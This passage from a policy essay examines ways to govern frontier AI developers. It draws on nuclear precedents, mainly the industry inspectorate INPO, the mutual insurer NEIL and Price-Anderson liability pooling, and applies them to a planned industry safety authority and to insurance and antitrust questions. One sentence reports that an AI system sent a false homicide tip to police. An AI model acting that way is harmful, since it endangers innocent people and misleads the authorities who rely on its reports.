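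Smaller developers can also contribute to research. Because Ai2 publishes its training data, outside scientists can trace how a model picked up a particular behavior, which they cannot do with Claude or ChatGPT. Their findings from a 32-billion-parameter model may not apply to much larger ones, however. Another drawback of publishing everything is that neither Ai2 nor the Apertus team can take back a model that people have downloaded. READ-COOP keeps its central software private, partly to prevent misuse, so it can still change or withdraw its service.

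Many supporters of cooperative AI worry about other harms. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Trebor Scholz and Mark Esposito call for cooperatives and public bodies to build their own data centers, data collections and applications around open models such as Apertus. They want to protect workers who review disturbing material and make public institutions less dependent on a few American companies. Their examples are mostly small, and they describe the cooperative computing projects as experimental. These projects can help the people they serve without being at the frontier, but they would not prevent someone from using another developer's model to help attack a power grid.

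Users could gain some influence over frontier models without building one by forming a purchasing cooperative, as small hardware stores did. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of $2.2 billion a year each. A cooperative with $12 billion a year could spend more than five times that average. It could refuse to buy any model that had not passed an independent safety test, and it would not need $117 billion in capital.

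Such a cooperative would have bargaining power only while several developers offered models of similar quality, so that it could switch between them. Its members might also prefer to use that power to get lower prices rather than safer models. But it could make a decision about safety once, with expert advice, on behalf of millions of people who would never read a test report.

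## Safety bodies and insurers owned by the firms they police

AI developers could also keep their present shareholders but jointly own a cooperative that inspects or insures them all. Its members would be few, rich and expert, so it would avoid the low turnout and shortage of capital that a cooperative of users would face. But it would have to police its own members. American nuclear power companies have run bodies like this for more than 40 years, and the leading AI companies began planning one in 2026.

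### Inspection by other companies

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake after the same kind of valve stuck, but they corrected it in time. Nobody had made sure that the Three Mile Island crew learned from the incident at Davis-Besse.

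The 1979 Three Mile Island accident injured nobody, but the cleanup took 14 years and cost more than $1 billion, according to Marsh's *5 Lessons from the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*. Other utilities feared that one more accident anywhere would turn the public against all reactors. An industry committee led by Byron Lee of Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago utility, recommended a permanent institute to improve how companies ran their plants, according to an account published by the National Academies. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in Atlanta in December 1979.

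The utilities fund INPO, but it is a nonprofit, so they have no claim on a surplus. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching people work. Between visits, INPO collects data on everything from single components to a plant's monthly output, and members can compare their plants with the rest of the industry. If INPO finds a serious gap, it writes an "area for improvement", as an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO also rates each plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

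The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot fine a plant or shut it down. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, attributes its influence to peer pressure among the utilities' chief executives. INPO's president, Zack Pate, gathered them once a year and showed them every company's latest ratings by name. An executive with a bad rating had to face colleagues whose own plants were at risk from his.

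INPO's criticism did not always work without government action. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In January 1988 Pate wrote a scathing letter to the company's directors, which soon led to the president's resignation and the chief executive's early retirement.

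### Sharing the cost of an accident

The utilities also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). It covers damage to the plants themselves and part of the cost of buying replacement power during a long shutdown. NEIL can charge its members extra after heavy losses and return surplus to them in good years.

Insurers use INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026). Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The threat of losing cover probably puts more pressure on a plant than a higher premium does. If a poor rating added 20 percent to a $5 million premium, the plant would pay an extra $1 million, whereas recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10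 million, according to Jeff Place of INPO. A plant without insurance could not operate, because the NRC requires $1.06 billion of property cover at each site.

NEIL insures the owners' property. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, deals with harm to people outside the plant. Each site must carry about $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, every operator in the country must pay a retrospective premium of up to about $166 million per reactor. With 95 reactors contributing, the two layers together provide about $16 billion.

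Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage to outsiders. Insurance pays the first $500 million, and reactor owners split the remaining $4.5 billion, at about $47 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors would owe almost $950 million for somebody else's mistake, so it has reason to want the other plants inspected. But the plant that had the accident would owe the same $47 million per reactor as the careful ones. Pooling therefore weakens each operator's incentive to protect outsiders unless someone monitors the operators.

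Devanney calls Price-Anderson a "suicide pact" and thinks it prompted the utilities to set up INPO, but the amounts at the time make this doubtful. In 1979 the retrospective premium was at most $5 million per reactor, and Congress did not raise it to $63 million until 1988. Claims and legal costs from Three Mile Island eventually came to about $71 million. The first layer of insurance was $140 million just before the accident, according to a timeline from American Nuclear Insurers, so the other operators owed nothing. They had more to fear from the public and the regulator, who could make every plant unprofitable.

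### Whether the plants became safer

The average American reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Reactors produced 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000. According to Camacho, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 credited INPO's work with reducing unexpected shutdowns and increasing time at full power.

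An industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee in March 2009 that radiation from a commercial American nuclear plant had not injured any member of the public in more than 50 years. That record is less informative about INPO's effect than it may seem, because more than 20 of those years came before INPO existed.

Meanwhile, the NRC ordered expensive alterations to plants after Three Mile Island and put its own inspectors at every site. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits federal reforms between 1979 and 1985 with helping to make the industry safer. Every utility joined INPO and every plant answered to the NRC, so researchers cannot study plants that had one without the other. The NRC also relies on INPO to oversee much of the industry's training. The evidence supports the combination of peer inspection and a strong regulator.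 It does not show what INPO would have achieved alone, though Peach Bottom suggests it would have achieved less.

The combination could also fail, as it did at Davis-Besse. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the cooling water. The industry had known since the 1980s that such leaks could corrode steel, and INPO teams had visited while the hole was growing. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had put off properly cleaning and inspecting the reactor head.

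The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but it let FirstEnergy wait until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern about the company's costs had strongly influenced that decision. The plant stayed closed for two years. In 1977 the industry had failed to share a warning. Sharing one was evidently not enough if managers had a financial reason to ignore it and inspectors did not insist that they act.

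Confidence in self-policing can also weaken government oversight. According to Camacho, NRC chair Ho Nieh has cited the nuclear industry's safety culture to justify plans that include fewer federal inspections.

### The AI companies' plan

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each proposed a body that would set safety standards, certify compliance and be able to limit access to dangerous models. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead with a body without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by early 2027 and tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

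*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned authority is modeled on FINRA, which polices American brokerage firms. The authority would set standards for testing AI models before release and for reporting accidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its planners had not said how it would enforce any of this. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry, the law requires nearly all brokers to join, and a federal agency approves its rules. Without such powers, the authority would be more like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in INPO's first years.

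On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed a voluntary accord. Each company would strengthen its internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and have a committee of its board review the results, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other", Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. But the accord's steps mostly have each company police itself. None gives a company the right to inspect its rivals, a right that INPO's members have.

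By October 20, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) was describing these efforts as an emerging "national self-governing structure", although the six companies were working on different versions of it. The government still played some role. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House told all AI companies that reporting security incidents and repairing the harm were "not optional".

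### Nuclear-style insurance for AI

An insurer could back such promises with money. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes adapting nuclear liability rules to disasters and near misses caused by frontier AI. The developer would be strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. It would also be exclusively liable, so victims would claim against the developer and not its suppliers or customers. Liability would be capped, and the developer would have to carry insurance.

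Insurance matters because a developer cannot pay victims more than it owns, which, as Reddy notes, weakens its incentive to spend on safety. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter regulation, since they would have to pay for failures. He presents this as a supplement to regulation. He has since joined a company that sells AI insurance. He discloses this in an article for the Institute for Law & AI, though he completed its research before joining.

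Private insurers may not be ready to cover AI, and some have begun to exclude it from their policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, for losses too large for the market. Congress could instead require developers to insure against catastrophes and encourage them to set up a mutual to provide the cover. A single mutual would have an advantage over competing insurers, because when several insurers price an unfamiliar risk, the lowest quote tends to come from the one that has underestimated it most.

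A pool would also change the decision about delaying a dangerous model. In the earlier example, a delay costs the developer $100 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. If five developers had to share the first $50 billion of damage equally, each would owe $10 billion. The delay would then save the developer $100 million in expected payments, which just covers its cost. It would also save the other four a total of $400 million, so they would have a reason to press for it. If the developer alone owed the $50 billion and had the money to pay it, the delay would save it $500 million, and it should choose to wait without any pressure.

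Mutual insurance among developers improves on a cooperative of users, but the improvement depends on what the insurance covers. A mutual like the nuclear insurer NEIL, which covers its members' own property, would have little financial reason to stop a model from helping criminals attack hospitals if the developer's data centers kept running. A nuclear accident, by contrast, usually harms the plant's owner as well as its neighbors, and Three Mile Island harmed the owner far more. To protect outsiders, an AI mutual would have to cover their losses. Even then, its premiums would not reflect the risk of a catastrophe that destroyed the insurer too, because it could not pay claims afterward.

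### Too few members, too little data

Five or six developers would make a small insurance pool. If each of five had a 2 percent chance a year of causing a $10 billion loss, independently of the others, and they shared losses equally, each would pay an average of $200 million a year. In about 90 percent of years nobody would pay anything, and in the rest each would owe at least $2 billion. A pool of 95 similar members would have the same average cost per member but much steadier bills. Accidents may not be independent, though, because developers use similar methods. One newly discovered weakness could affect all their models in the same week, leaving no member with money to cover the others' losses.

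The 2 percent figure is invented, and an insurer would have little basis for a better one. Nuclear insurers also started without accident data, but engineers could study how pumps and valves fail in a plant that would stay much the same for decades, whereas a frontier developer replaces its best model within months. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests an exercise like one the government runs for terrorism insurance, in which insurers estimate their losses from an imagined attack, such as a bomb in a port. The exercise would help insurers estimate how much an AI disaster might cost, but not how likely one is.

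Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure risks that private insurers cannot cover. The government would charge developers fees based on surveys of experts, including the developers' own, with rewards designed to encourage honest answers. The surveys could produce a usable price, though it would still be based on opinion.

Another difficulty is that an inspection every two years, which suits a reactor, would be too slow for a developer that might train and release several models between visits. An AI inspectorate would need people inside each company all the time, or direct access to its test results.

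### Rivals as inspectors

Members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had little to lose by helping one another because most American utilities had a local monopoly in 1979. A manager from Ohio could inspect a plant in Georgia without learning anything that would win him customers. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers watch its training runs would reveal its most valuable secrets. The rival would also gain customers by recommending a delay, even if the model was safe. Inspectors would therefore have to come from outside the companies.

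Firms can compete and still keep high safety standards. From the late 1990s, many American reactors passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that safety did not get worse at these plants and may have improved on some measures. But INPO and the NRC still oversaw them, and a reactor that avoids safety problems also sells more electricity, whereas an AI developer gets no comparable reward for a safety delay.

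AI companies already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit founded in 2023. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies use the forum to exchange evidence of Chinese competitors copying their models. It is much easier for companies to report an attack by a common rival than to admit their own failures.

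INPO encouraged such admissions by keeping its reports secret, but secrecy makes it hard for the public to judge either the plants or their inspectors. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a campaign group. An AI body might keep engineers' accounts of near misses confidential but publish its ratings, so that customers and legislators could see which companies it had rated poorly.

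It is less clear whether AI developers are hostages of each other. A serious accident at one company could bring strict laws for all of them, and the White House's response to the false homicide tip applied to the whole industry. But a company's customers can move to a rival the same day, and rivals have less to fear from a company's mistakes when the public blames that company more than AI in general.

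Newcomers may feel even less attached to the industry's reputation. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Some of the rest said it was too early to commit, while others hoped to join later. These startups will still need permission to run their reactors, whereas an AI developer that ignored the standards authority could keep selling its models. Developers of freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese, would be especially hard to bring in.

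### An agreement to slow down, and who writes the rules

Cooperation among rivals also carries a legal risk. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this made the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint centers on September 12, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed.

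Public agreement with an essay may not amount to a contract, and the suit had not established that any company slowed down because of it. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself and don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. Their lawyer argues that private agreements among powerful companies themselves endanger safety. Even so, members of a user-owned developer might use the suit's claim that a slower pace harms subscribers to argue against a safety delay.

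A body that only inspected its members and published what it found would run less risk of breaking antitrust law than one that told them when to release their models. A mutual insurer might have more freedom, because American law partly exempts insurance from antitrust rules. But the exemption doesn't cover boycotts, so an insurer owned by the largest developers could not safely refuse to cover a smaller competitor in order to drive it out of the market.

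The largest members might also write standards that only they can afford to meet. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), which draws on The Information's report, says the authority would decide which models are powerful enough to need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round, and some people in the industry fear that these developers would have little say in rules that might later apply to them. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was on the planners' list of possible scientific advisers, though they had not yet approached everyone on it.

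An older case shows how a firm can use such a body against a competitor. In 1971 a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, the leading maker of a safety device for boilers, sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped draft a committee letter that cast doubt on the safety of a competing device made by Hydrolevel, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the letter to discourage customers from buying it. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable under antitrust law. An AI standards body could face a harder problem, because a rule against releasing powerful models for anyone to download might protect the public and also be very profitable for companies that keep their models private.

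A government agency with the power to approve the standards and hear appeals from excluded companies could reduce both dangers. Courts have often protected financial self-regulators from antitrust suits because a federal agency supervises them. According to Stan, the three AI companies originally wanted federal oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration.
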